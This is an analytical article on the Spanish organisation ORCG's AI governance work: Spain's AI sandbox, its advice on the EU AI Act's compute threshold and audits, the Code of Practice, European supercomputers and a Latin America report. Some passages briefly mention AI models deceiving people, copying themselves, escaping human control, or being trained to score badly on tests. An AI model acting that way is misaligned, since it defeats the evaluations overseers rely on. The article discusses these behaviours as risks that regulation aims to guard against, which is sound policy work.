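# The annual reviews of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales and its AI governance work

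## Origins, goals and first AI work in Spain, to mid-2023

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) is a small organisation that tries to get governments in Spain and Latin America to prepare for global catastrophes, including those that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. Its earlier documents use the shorter name Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm human well-being across the world. Such an event could be natural, like a pandemic, a supervolcano or a large asteroid, or come from human activity, like nuclear war, bioterrorism or a dangerous new technology. ORCG worries that people could use AI to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe on their own because nobody can control them.

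Much of the public record of ORCG's work is on the Effective Altruism Forum, the online discussion board of a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many readers give to charity or work for foundations, so organisations post their results and budgets there and answer questions in the comments. ORCG's coordinator, Jorge Torres, posting as JorgeTorresC, appealed for donations on 11 November 2024 and published the review of the year soon after, on 18 December. Staff write these reviews for an audience that includes possible donors. The reviews are good evidence of what the staff produced but weaker evidence of what difference it made.

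The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The EU institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023 and adopted the law in 2024. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, those used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, policing and essential infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. The final text also sets requirements for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, with stricter requirements for the most capable models. The law does not cover military systems. When ORCG took up AI in early 2023, the law was still a draft, and Spain had agreed to try it out on companies first.

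### Before February 2023

*Recap 2023* (ORCG, 2023) gives February 2023 as the month the organisation emerged. That date fits the arrival of a paid team, but the project is at least fifteen months older.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales began with a Spanish-language website designed by Jaime Sevilla, Juan García, Laura González and Jaime Andrés Fernández. The charity Ayuda Efectiva paid for the site's upkeep. In the launch post, the organisation said it would promote the site among Spanish civil servants who work on risk management. Sevilla, García and Ángela María Aristizábal then interviewed the directors of six Spanish civil protection bodies, which coordinate the response to fires, floods and other emergencies. They published the results in November 2021 as *Catástrofes y Protección Civil en España*.

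The civil protection officials were friendly and open to working together. However, in the comments under Sevilla, García and Aristizábal's *Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants* (2021), Sevilla told a reader that the officials would not currently consider plans for specific global risks and had "no patience for hypotheticals". Spanish law also fixes the list of risks that need their own plan, so changing it would require new legislation. AI was more promising in this respect because the state was already writing rules for it and setting up an agency.

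One result of the pilot was that Madrid's city council invited the three to help update its emergency plan. Sevilla (2021), in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain*, wrote that they would be signing a collaboration agreement. In a later recruitment post, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales said the agreement had been signed. ORCG did not mention it in its 2023 review. The recruitment post also listed a study of Spain as a testbed for European AI regulation among future projects, an early sign of the AI work.

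### The team and its three goals

Sevilla, García and colleagues (2023) presented the new staff on 3 March in *Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team*. Sevilla and García formed the board. Sevilla directed Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI, and García was research manager at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Jorge Torres, a Colombian geologist, coordinated the projects. Mónica Ulloa, an anthropologist, and Daniela Tiznado, a food engineer, were "policy transfer officers", and Roberto Tinoco, a lawyer with eleven years in the public sector, was "science diplomat". Andrea Castillo ran operations and Claudette Salinas worked on governance as a research affiliate. Guillem Bas, whose main interest was AI governance, joined as an intern and three months later was first author on the organisation's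 main AI report.

The team announced three subjects: food supply in a nuclear winter, disease surveillance in Latin America, and AI regulation in Spain. It had money for only three months, so it put food first, and the other two had to wait for donors.

The case for working on AI rested on Spain's potential influence abroad. Spain was the EU's test site for its AI rules, so good practice there could spread to other member states. EU rules can in turn spread abroad through what researchers call the Brussels effect, in which companies that want to sell in Europe may find it easier to build one product that meets EU rules and sell it everywhere. Each step is plausible, but the effect shrinks at each one, because a Spanish trial has to change European practice, which then has to change what developers do in California or Beijing. The team also expected to be able to connect Spain's state secretariat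 for digitalisation and AI (SEDIA) with foreign experts on AI safety.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is an organisation's written account of how its activities are supposed to lead to the results it wants. ORCG wrote its own after the 2023 review, so it could not have guided the first year's work. It is still the best yardstick for that work and for what came later, because in it ORCG states what success would look like. Its main aim is that governments adopt policies to prevent or soften global catastrophes, and it sets out five steps towards that. ORCG describes them in general terms; for AI they might look like this:

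1. **Agenda.** ORCG uses a political opening to bring the issue before decision-makers. A Spanish official who deals with AI and privacy agrees to a meeting about AI and biological weapons.
2. **Understanding.** The official learns enough to decide well, and can explain why a model with very broad abilities may need different rules from a program that sorts job applications.
3. **Formal policy.** A proposal enters a law or a national plan, for instance a duty on developers to let outsiders test their most capable models.
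4. **Implementation.** The supervisory agency hires people who can judge those tests, and it acts when a model fails.
5. **Transfer.** Chile or Colombia sees the rule working and adopts something similar.

ORCG can achieve much of the first two steps itself by holding meetings and workshops. From the third step on, legislators and agencies make the decisions, and they hear from many other people as well, so a claim of success needs some evidence that ORCG's advice mattered. ORCG attached no measures or targets to the steps. Their order also fits AI in Spain rather badly, because the law came from Brussels and the Spanish trial was a rehearsal of step four while step three was still going on.

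The second aim is research, particularly in Spanish. ORCG says this research is meant to add to knowledge, draw scientists and young people in the region into the field, and make the organisation more credible to the officials it wants to advise. An early example is a review of how researchers classify AI risks, which the journal *Analecta Política* accepted in 2023.

ORCG also argues that this work needs a regional organisation. It says that policy advice has to fit each country's institutions and that generic advice can backfire. The advice also has to be worded to suit the culture as well as the language, and building trust takes years of contact. Most groups in the field work in English-speaking countries or in central and northern Europe, so ORCG expects a newcomer to find easier gains in its own region, which has 20 countries and some 680 million people. On AI, ORCG points to Spain's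 presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023 and to a February 2023 declaration in which nearly all Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

These examples show that the region's governments can matter to AI policy. The argument from neglect is weaker, because a field can be neglected either because nobody has looked at it or because there is less to find, and the companies that build the most capable models are outside the region. ORCG's team conceded in June 2023 that Spain, and Europe in general, had no large training runs comparable to those of the United States or China.

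### Proposals for the Spanish sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which companies apply new rules to their products with help from the authorities. Spain and the European Commission presented the first one for the AI Act in June 2022. It had a budget of about 4.3 million euros and was expected to last three years. The team's first substantial AI text, *Proposals for the AI Regulatory Sandbox in Spain*, dates from about April 2023 and contains four ideas for the sandbox.

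The first was independent audits of a company's governance, the model itself and its applications. Auditors would run the model on the company's own hardware to prevent confidential details from leaking. Next, the state should learn to identify the most capable models, known as "frontier" models, by their training compute, the number of calculations used to train them. Developers would tell the authorities when they passed a certain amount. Outside auditors would then test for dangerous abilities, such as manipulating vulnerable users or acquiring resources without human help, and the developer could not sell the model without the auditors' approval.

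Under one of the other two ideas, the national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) and Spain's new AI supervisory agency (AESIA) would build a network of independent professionals for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Under the other, the authorities would pool reports of serious incidents, which the draft Act already obliged companies to submit, in a database so that developers could learn from each other's failures.

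The team judged that all this would cost relatively little, but gave no figures. A reader on the Forum raised a more basic objection, calling the Act "somewhat irrelevant to AGI stuff" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's). The objection had some merit in April 2023, because the Commission's original draft, which the team had summarised, sorted systems by their field of use and took little account of how capable a model was. The team replied that handling minor risks well is the basis for handling catastrophic ones.

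### The June report

Torres posted the full report on 15 June. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023) draws on published research and interviews with experts, including Markus Anderljung, who studies AI governance, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The team classed risks as "adversarial" if they have an identifiable culprit, either a person who misuses AI or an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. "Structural" risks, such as mass unemployment or the spread of false information, come from using the technology on a large scale. The report makes nine recommendations and, for most of them, lists the bodies that should carry them out.

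| Recommendation | What the team asked for | Bodies named |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Find systems in the EU register with training compute above 10²⁵ operations; have developers register them at least three months before sale | AESIA, SEDIA, Barcelona Supercomputing Center, AMETIC (industry association) |
| Audits | Outside audits for frontier models, stronger internal checks for other systems | AESIA, ENAC (national accreditation body), OdiseIA and AI4People (forums on responsible AI) |
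| Red teaming | A standing network of independent professionals | AESIA, INCIBE, the military's Joint Cyberspace Command, ministries |
| Risk management | Good practice for meeting the Act's requirements | AESIA |
| Databases | Anonymous records of incidents and of foreseeable risks | AESIA, INCIBE |
| Providers' liability | Keep the original provider liable if others change a system's purpose, or if any use poses an unacceptable risk | AESIA |
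| Intervention plans | A market surveillance plan, and safeguards that make withdrawal possible | SEDIA |
| Foundation models | Bring general-purpose systems and the large models beneath them under the Act | None |
| Military AI | Guidelines for applying humanitarian law | None |

The biggest advance on the April text is a numerical threshold of 10²⁵ operations for training compute. The team chose compute because it is objective, and hard to hide because a large training run needs a great deal of hardware and electricity. It believed that only GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had passed the threshold. It also noted that any fixed threshold would need regular revision, because better algorithms were having the same effect as a doubling of compute every nine months. Spain was a long way below the threshold. The team put the peak speed of MareNostrum 5, Barcelona's new supercomputer, at 314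 petaflops, or 3.14 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about a year of continuous running.

The choice of recipients is less convincing. Six of the nine recommendations went to AESIA, which was not yet working. According to Out-Law News, the government issued the decree to establish it in August 2023 and expected it to start in early December. A national agency also could not deliver everything on the list. For example, it was up to the Parliament and the Council to decide how long a provider stays liable, and they were then proposing different answers.

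### What Spain's sandbox and AESIA took up

These proposals did not lead to AESIA's creation, since the team itself described the agency in April as already part of the government's plans. They could more plausibly have influenced the sandbox, but their timing was poor. The government consulted the public on its draft decree from 19 to 29 May, according to Uría Menéndez's *A new “sandbox” for artificial intelligence* (2023). The April article came out before the consultation opened, and the June report came out more than two weeks after it closed.

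The final decree of November 2023 does match one of the team's concerns. Toni Lorente of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, had warned in his interview for the June report that a sandbox without general-purpose systems would teach little about them. Legal AIR's *Spain legislates the EU's first AI Act Regulatory Sandbox* lists general-purpose systems and foundation models among those that could enter the sandbox. But the Council and the Parliament had already included such systems in their versions of the Act, so Spain had enough reason to include them without ORCG's advice.

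The trial turned out differently. Spain's digital ministry closed it on 12 June 2026. The ministry's press release, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), reports 44 applications, from which the ministry chose 12 systems, all high-risk; 11 finished. It does not mention a compute threshold, outside audits of frontier models or an incident database, which were the parts of ORCG's programme aimed most directly at catastrophe, though a three-page celebratory release would not list everything.

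The closest match is in risk management, which the team had wanted the sandbox to concentrate on. AESIA (2025) published a guide to it, developed from the trial. The guide explains how companies can identify risks, score each one by multiplying its probability by its impact, and choose a response. One worked example is a program that recommends employees for promotion, where an outsider might tamper with the training data and cause discrimination. No chapter deals with red teaming. The Act requires risk management from every provider of a high-risk system, so a guide was likely regardless of ORCG's recommendations. If managing minor risks is good preparation for managing catastrophic ones, as the team argued in April, the guide is still some progress, but it is hard to credit ORCG for it.

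In September 2023 the team issued a second Spanish version of the June report, *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), with a foreword by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist in the European Parliament who had a vote on the law. He praised the report as an excellent step towards public awareness of AI's risks. Most of his foreword was about the Parliament's position and the need to teach citizens about AI, and he did not mention the compute threshold or the outside audits.

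## The 2023 review and ORCG's part in the EU AI Act

ORCG posted its first annual review on 14 December 2023, five days after the EU institutions announced a political agreement on the AI Act. The staff had written advice for those negotiations during the autumn, but in the review they made no claim about the outcome. Most of the post lists what they had produced in nine months: four reports, four academic papers, three policy documents, and talks, videos and web articles. Although the team had made food its top priority in March, six of the eleven reports, papers and policy documents are mainly about AI. Journals had accepted three of the four papers but not yet published them. The fourth was a non-public submission to the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy.

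ORCG's clearest policy result was in Argentina, where it reports that it supported the drafting of the National Plan for Disaster Risk Reduction 2024–2030. It wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes, which the technical commission for information and risk scenarios added to its working manual. The chapter deals with a sudden loss of sunlight, for instance after a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption. Argentina is one of the few countries that could probably still feed its own people and export a surplus in such a scenario.

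This claim is more specific than most claims of influence, and an Argentine official could confirm or deny it. But the chapter is an internal government document, and its inclusion in a manual for the people drafting a plan does not mean the plan will include a commitment. ORCG listed nothing comparable for AI.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Council and the Parliament, which both had to approve the AI Act, disagreed about how to add general-purpose models to the Commission's draft. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. In May 2023 the Parliament settled on duties that would apply to foundation models before anyone built them into a product. Providers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, document the model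 and register it in an EU database. These duties would apply to every foundation model, and smaller developers objected to the burden.

Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle such differences in closed meetings called trilogues. Spain, as president of the Council, negotiated for the governments and drafted compromises. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) quotes a newsletter reporting that, at a trilogue on 2 and 3 October, the Commission suggested basic good practice for all foundation models and further duties, such as evaluations or outside audits, for some.

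Spain circulated its own version on 17 October. It proposed transparency requirements for all foundation models, additional requirements for "very capable" models, and separate rules for systems with very many users. Computing power would determine which models counted as very capable, and vetted outsiders would red-team those models. The European AI Forum rejected the computing power criterion in an industry statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). It argued that the amount of computation has no bearing on how dangerous a model is, that a threshold would need constant updating, and that companies could easily get around it.

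After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. France, Germany and Italy then opposed it, wanting what Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (2023) summarised as "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. The French developer Mistral AI also complained loudly about the cost of compliance. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reported that negotiators finished another meeting on 27 November with no progress on the issue.

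A presidency note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contained what Spain itself called "only very limited obligations". It set a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a separate test of 10,000 business users. By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) had lowered the compute threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵, and required providers of the most capable models to test them adversarially. The institutions reached agreement a few days later. France, Germany and Italy got the codes of conduct they had asked for, but Agence Europe reported that these would help companies comply with binding rules, not replace them. The later Code of Practice originated in this agreement.

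### ORCG's advice to the negotiators

Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, made six recommendations to the negotiators in October, each with a passage they could paste into the law. Four of them concern frontier models:

- **Compute threshold.** The law should set frontier models apart from other foundation models, at first by their training compute. Limiting the strictest rules to a handful of companies would both protect small developers and justify asking more of the large ones.
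- **Independent evaluation.** Outside experts should test whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by copying itself or deceiving people, and whether it tends to do so. They should allow for later improvements by users.
- **Risk management.** Providers should reduce risks to an acceptable level throughout a model's life, using methods from other safety-critical industries.
- **Deployment safeguards.** Providers should control access to their models, keep logs of use, and have plans for restricting or shutting down a model after an incident. Bas also wanted the original developer to share liability with companies that modify the model.

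The fifth recommendation was for an AI Office with its own legal personality, independent of the Commission, to set the thresholds and coordinate evaluations. The last was to give frontier models no exemption for being open source. A developer can do little if something goes wrong after it has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so Bas thought it should be especially sure beforehand that the model is safe. He was willing to exempt smaller open models, which outside researchers use to study how AI works.

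After the October trilogue, negotiators broadly supported a "very capable" category but had not settled on a definition. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas proposed a general definition based on a wide range of high capabilities and a resource-intensive training process. The Commission would set the figures separately, because any figure in the law itself would soon be out of date. He also considered using test scores or the number of users. Test scores give more information about what a model can do, but tests soon become too easy, and a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on them. The number of users is known only after release.

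In *The EU AI Act*, Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024) compared the Parliament's draft with researchers' proposals for frontier models. They found a basis for reporting on large training runs but no explicit duty to report them. The draft named suitable ways of assessing models, such as evaluation by independent experts, but only as examples, so companies might treat them as suggestions. The largest gap was control after release, because the authorities would struggle to stop a harmful model if its provider had built no means of doing so. The article came out after the political agreement, so it could have influenced the negotiators only in draft form.

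### How a compute threshold works

Bas describes two ways of counting the operations in a training run. The developer can multiply the operations in one pass through the network by the number of passes. It can also multiply the top speed of its chips by the training time and the utilisation rate. The utilisation rate is the share of their top speed that the chips actually reach, usually 30 to 40 per cent.

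If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 35 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. After 100 days the total is about 9 × 10²⁴, just under the Act's threshold of 10²⁵, which the company crosses around day 110. An auditor can check this against the size of the model. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 10²⁵ operations. Barcelona's MareNostrum 5 would take about a year to reach the threshold at its peak speed, but nearly three years at 35 per cent utilisation.

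The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

The number of models the rules cover depends heavily on the exact threshold. Bas suggested starting at 10²⁴. His list, based on Epoch's data, has nine models above that level, and only GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, is above 10²⁵. None reached the 10²⁶ in Spain's November note. At 10²³, the rules would have covered about twenty more models, including BLOOM, an open model whose makers probably could not have afforded to comply.

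Stanford CRFM preferred to select models by their effect on society, such as how many people or applications use them. That addresses the European AI Forum's complaint that computation is not the same as risk. However, a regulator can estimate compute before a model is on sale, while any harm may already have begun by the time the regulator can count users. Compute makes more sense as a first filter than as a measure of danger.

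The June report had already warned that better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold. Bas cites a later estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute a language model needs to reach a given performance halves every 5 to 13 months. Over three years, that would cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly 7 to 150.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a paper that Bas wrote with researchers at Epoch and that ORCG lists in its review, addresses another weakness. Developers and users can improve a finished model by giving it tools such as a web browser, by prompting it better, or by running it inside software that breaks a task into steps. Bas and his co-authors converted each gain into the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold,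 while the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

At that rate, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations could perform some tasks as well as one trained with more than 10²⁵, while its official count hardly changed. A cautious legislator would therefore set the threshold well below the level at which models become dangerous, and Bas argued for a conservative figure on these grounds. The Commission's power to add smaller models could make up for a high threshold, but only if its staff can recognise dangerous capabilities. Researchers were still working on how to do that in 2025, when the Commission's research service published *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025).

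### The six recommendations and the final Act

EU legislators revised the Act in 2026 but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*.

| Recommendation | What the Act contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate category with a compute threshold | A category of models with systemic risk; 10²⁵ operations, which the Commission can change | Adopted, with a higher figure than Bas suggested |
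| Evaluation by independent experts | Model evaluation and adversarial testing, which providers may do themselves | Partly adopted |
| Risk management with outside experts | A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks; no duty to involve outsiders | Partly adopted |
| Control of access, logs and contingency plans | Reports on serious incidents and possible corrective measures; cybersecurity | Mostly absent |
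| Independent AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission | Partly adopted |
| No open-source exemption for frontier models | The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk | Adopted |

The loss of independent testing is the most serious, because Bas wanted outsiders to test the models so that companies would not judge their own. Stanford CRFM noted that outside auditing had been part of the Spanish position, so the negotiators knew of the idea and dropped it. Bas's plan for the AI Office also had problems early on. On 7 November, Spain proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

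### Did ORCG influence the Act?

In its theory of change, ORCG states that legislators adopted several of its proposals, which would be the third of the theory's five steps. In its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, from early 2024, ORCG claims less, saying it is pleased to have contributed information towards a formula that ties duties to criteria such as training compute. The table supports the stronger claim only in that the law contains some of what ORCG asked for, and it doesn't show whether ORCG's proposals were the reason.

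Much of the advice was already in the Parliament's draft, which included an independent AI Office, risk reduction and model evaluation, and applied to open-source models. Bas's clause on evaluation keeps the Parliament's list of qualities a model should have, from "predictability" to "corrigibility", and makes an optional method mandatory. Reusing the Parliament's wording was sensible, but it means similar wording in the final law could have come straight from the Parliament.

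Bas acknowledged that the tiers were not ORCG's idea either, and credited other people with giving the approach momentum before Spain took it up. One was Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament, who in July had proposed a special category for the most important models, with compute as one possible measure. The position paper cites a web page dated 11 October, so the paper appeared after the Commission had suggested tiers and at most six days before Spain circulated its own version.

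Larger organisations had made similar proposals. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) had used *FLI Position Paper* to call for outside assessments, checks on customers and a new EU agency. They opposed splitting general-purpose systems into classes, so Spain probably did not take its tiers from them. By November the Spanish approach had many supporters, including the Mozilla Foundation and the researchers and campaign groups behind the open letter described in Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*.

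The best evidence that ORCG influenced the law is its June report, *AI Risk management in Spain*. The report came out four months before Spain's document, included recommendations for SEDIA among others, and used the same compute threshold as the law, 10²⁵. Spanish officials could have taken the idea to Brussels. But if they took the number from ORCG, it is odd that Spain proposed 10²⁶ in late November, when ORCG had already moved to 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted a round number that covered only GPT-4 would also have arrived at 10²⁵.

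The more modest claim, that some negotiators may have found ORCG's work useful, is easier to believe. In November they needed a workable definition of a very capable model, and Bas gave them a method of counting, a list of models and a discussion of the alternatives. Yet neither the theory of change nor the retrospective names an official who used ORCG's advice or a passage of the law that came from it. ORCG's final advice is easiest to trace on the figure itself, and there the negotiators did not follow it. They wrote a number into the law, and it was ten times higher than the one Bas had suggested.

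## The 2024 review: applying the EU AI Act and turning to Latin America

When ORCG posted its second review on 18 December 2024, the AI Act was law and companies needed to know how to comply with it. ORCG gave the most prominence to three AI projects in the copy of the review it posted on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. Its staff were helping to draft the EU's Code of Practice, had published a report on Europe's public supercomputers, and had designed a new project called the AI Risk Explorer. The review also lists seventeen reports, papers, briefs and research notes, nine of them mainly about AI. Some continue the work on the Act, such as a set of infographics on the rules for general-purpose models. Others deal with Latin America, which had been a smaller part of ORCG's AI work until then.

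### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how providers should assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Code of Practice supplies that detail. The Code is voluntary. Providers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance another way.

The Commission's AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Independent experts chaired four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. The chairs wrote each draft and revised it after participants commented in meetings and in writing. Drafts appeared in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and the Commission published the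 final text on 10 July 2025.

ORCG took part in several of these groups, with support from the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. It did not specify which groups or what it proposed in them. The review came out one day before the second draft, so it was too early to report any result. The one benefit ORCG mentioned was contact with other organisations working on AI safety and governance.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of the most capable models. A company that signs it must write down in advance how it will test its models and how much risk it will accept. For every such model it must consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It then evaluates the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report by the time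 of release. It must also protect the model's weights from theft and report serious incidents, within two days in the worst cases.

The Code also restores some of the independent testing that negotiators left out of the Act. Signatories must let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. Many others besides Bas had asked for this, so ORCG deserves little of the credit.

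OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The underlying duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By late 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them.

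### Europe's public supercomputers

The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools money from the EU, 35 states and private partners to build supercomputers, mostly for science. In 2024 the EU changed its rules to allow "AI Factories", which combine these machines with data, services and specialists for companies and researchers working on AI. In *Compute for Good*, Bas and Acelas (2024) asked what the machines were good for. They first ruled out helping European companies train frontier models, a use that politicians such as Emmanuel Macron had hoped for.

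Speed alone does not rule it out. JUPITER, the German machine then under construction, would have 24,000 chips and a top speed of about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at the low numerical precision that AI training uses. At 35 per cent utilisation, the whole machine would pass the Act's compute threshold in two weeks. (Supercomputer rankings use a higher precision, at which chips are much slower. ORCG's 2023 figure for MareNostrum 5 was a rating of that kind, so the Barcelona machine would also reach the threshold much sooner than it implies.)

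But competitors had far more computing power. xAI had reportedly built a cluster four times as fast as JUPITER, and Meta was planning for 25 times JUPITER's computing power. EuroHPC also reserved at most 20 per cent of the time on its AI machines for AI and data-intensive projects, though companies could apply through other schemes. With a fifth of JUPITER, the same training run would take ten weeks. The European companies most able to train a large model, such as Mistral AI, already rented or owned computing power elsewhere.

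Bas and Acelas therefore wanted EuroHPC to serve people the market does not serve well. They suggested applications in healthcare, cybersecurity and climate adaptation, and models for smaller languages, such as Poro 34B, which researchers trained on Finland's LUMI supercomputer to write good Finnish. Projects in biotechnology and cybersecurity would need stricter vetting because others could misuse the results.

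EuroHPC's smallest allocations were too large for safety researchers. A project had to request at least 7,000 node-hours on Slovenia's Vega, or 28,000 chip-hours. The final fine-tuning of Alpaca, a well-known academic language model, took 24 chip-hours, about a thousandth as much. Projects could also use only 10 per cent of their allocation to run finished models. That rule is ill-suited to safety research, because evaluating a model or studying its internal workings means running it repeatedly. Bas and Acelas proposed a minimum of about 200 node-hours and no limit on running models.

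Bas and Acelas also wanted the AI Office to have its own computing time. It would use some for tests and give most of it to universities and outside evaluators, along with credits for using companies' models. They cited as a precedent the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit whose cluster had supported more than a hundred academic papers. Deeper tests, in which evaluators retrain a model or examine its weights, would need a secure cluster, probably in a physically isolated building. Companies would also have to hand over their models, their most valuable property, and Bas and Acelas had fewer suggestions for how to get them to do so.

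Their last proposal was to treat all this as a trial for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Countries would share the cost of machines and researchers that none would pay for alone. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised something similar in July 2024. Cost estimates ranged from €35 billion to €120 billion over three to seven years. Even the lowest is five times EuroHPC's budget for 2021–2027, so a trial could show whether public bodies choose projects well, but not whether they could build and run something so large.

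EU policy has since moved towards more computing power of every kind. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts 12 supercomputers bought so far, including JUPITER and its French counterpart, Alice Recoque. EU Space (2026) reports that the AI Factories and their smaller branches have mobilised €2.6 billion, and expects Europe's AI computing capacity to grow fivefold. It says they are meant to develop large models and applications, which is closer to the politicians' hopes than to ORCG's advice. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, so the EU is entering the race that Bas and Acelas thought EuroHPC should stay out of. The CERN idea made a modest start in November 2025, when the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot virtual institute that pools computing power, data and talent for AI in science. Von der Leyen had made her promise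 before ORCG's report came out, so the pilot is weak evidence of ORCG's influence.

### The report on Latin America

*Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, ORCG's largest piece of work on the region, was posted on the Forum on 9 January 2024. It examines how 19 countries prepare for disasters. Its main contributors, Salinas, Ulloa and Bas, interviewed disaster officials and risk researchers. They found that Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Colombia and Peru ranked highest in a regional index of AI governance, yet none of the five had included AI in its national risk management plan. Costa Rica had gone furthest on the related danger of cyberattacks, but it wrote its emergency plan only after an attack hit thirty public institutions in 2022. ORCG wants governments to plan for such risks before they materialise.

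ORCG made three proposals on AI. The first was that each country adopt an AI strategy and an AI law and put one institution in charge, and that this institution's risk assessments feed into the national plan. The second was that governments monitor the spread of AI through public services and infrastructure, order unsafe products off the market, and track AI's effects on jobs and inequality. The third was that they take part in international talks so that the rules aren't written without them.

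This is sensible but mild for a report about catastrophes. The examples are a hospital waiting list that might discriminate and a power grid that must withstand attack. ORCG did ask for strict safety standards wherever companies train models in the region, but it did not propose a threshold or test like those it had recommended to the EU.

In 2024 ORCG reissued the report with a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico and a member of The Elders, a group of retired world leaders. ORCG says this brought significant media attention, and its review lists an article about the report in the newspaper *El Heraldo* and an interview with García in Colombia's *El Tiempo*. A famous name can help a report reach officials, which counts towards the first step of the theory of change. ORCG did not name any government that had acted on the report.

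A reader on the Forum welcomed the report but criticised it in detail. They thought ORCG's definition of a global catastrophic risk was broad enough to include the 2008 financial crisis, and that much of the material, on local disasters and insurance, had no direct connection to the three risks ORCG had chosen. They also noted that the report barely mentioned Brazil and Mexico, which have more than half of the region's people and output, and that it used an estimate of disaster losses more than twenty years old.

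The complaint about the definition is right but matters little, since ORCG immediately narrows the subject to AI, biological risks and a sudden loss of sunlight. The complaint about insurance is more serious. ORCG recommends an insurance programme with reinsurance, in which insurers pass part of their losses on to other insurers. That works for an earthquake in Chile because insurers elsewhere are unharmed. In a global catastrophe, all insurers would have losses at once, and as the reader pointed out, no existing system could survive that. ORCG suggests that states cover losses above a certain limit, but states would be in the same position.

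One defence of the emphasis on ordinary disasters is that the agencies that deal with floods and earthquakes would also have to write the plans for larger catastrophes, so ORCG had to start with how they work. ORCG did not make this argument on the Forum, where the criticism is the only comment under the post. The reader who made the criticism had also sent it by e-mail.

### Does the region matter for AI governance?

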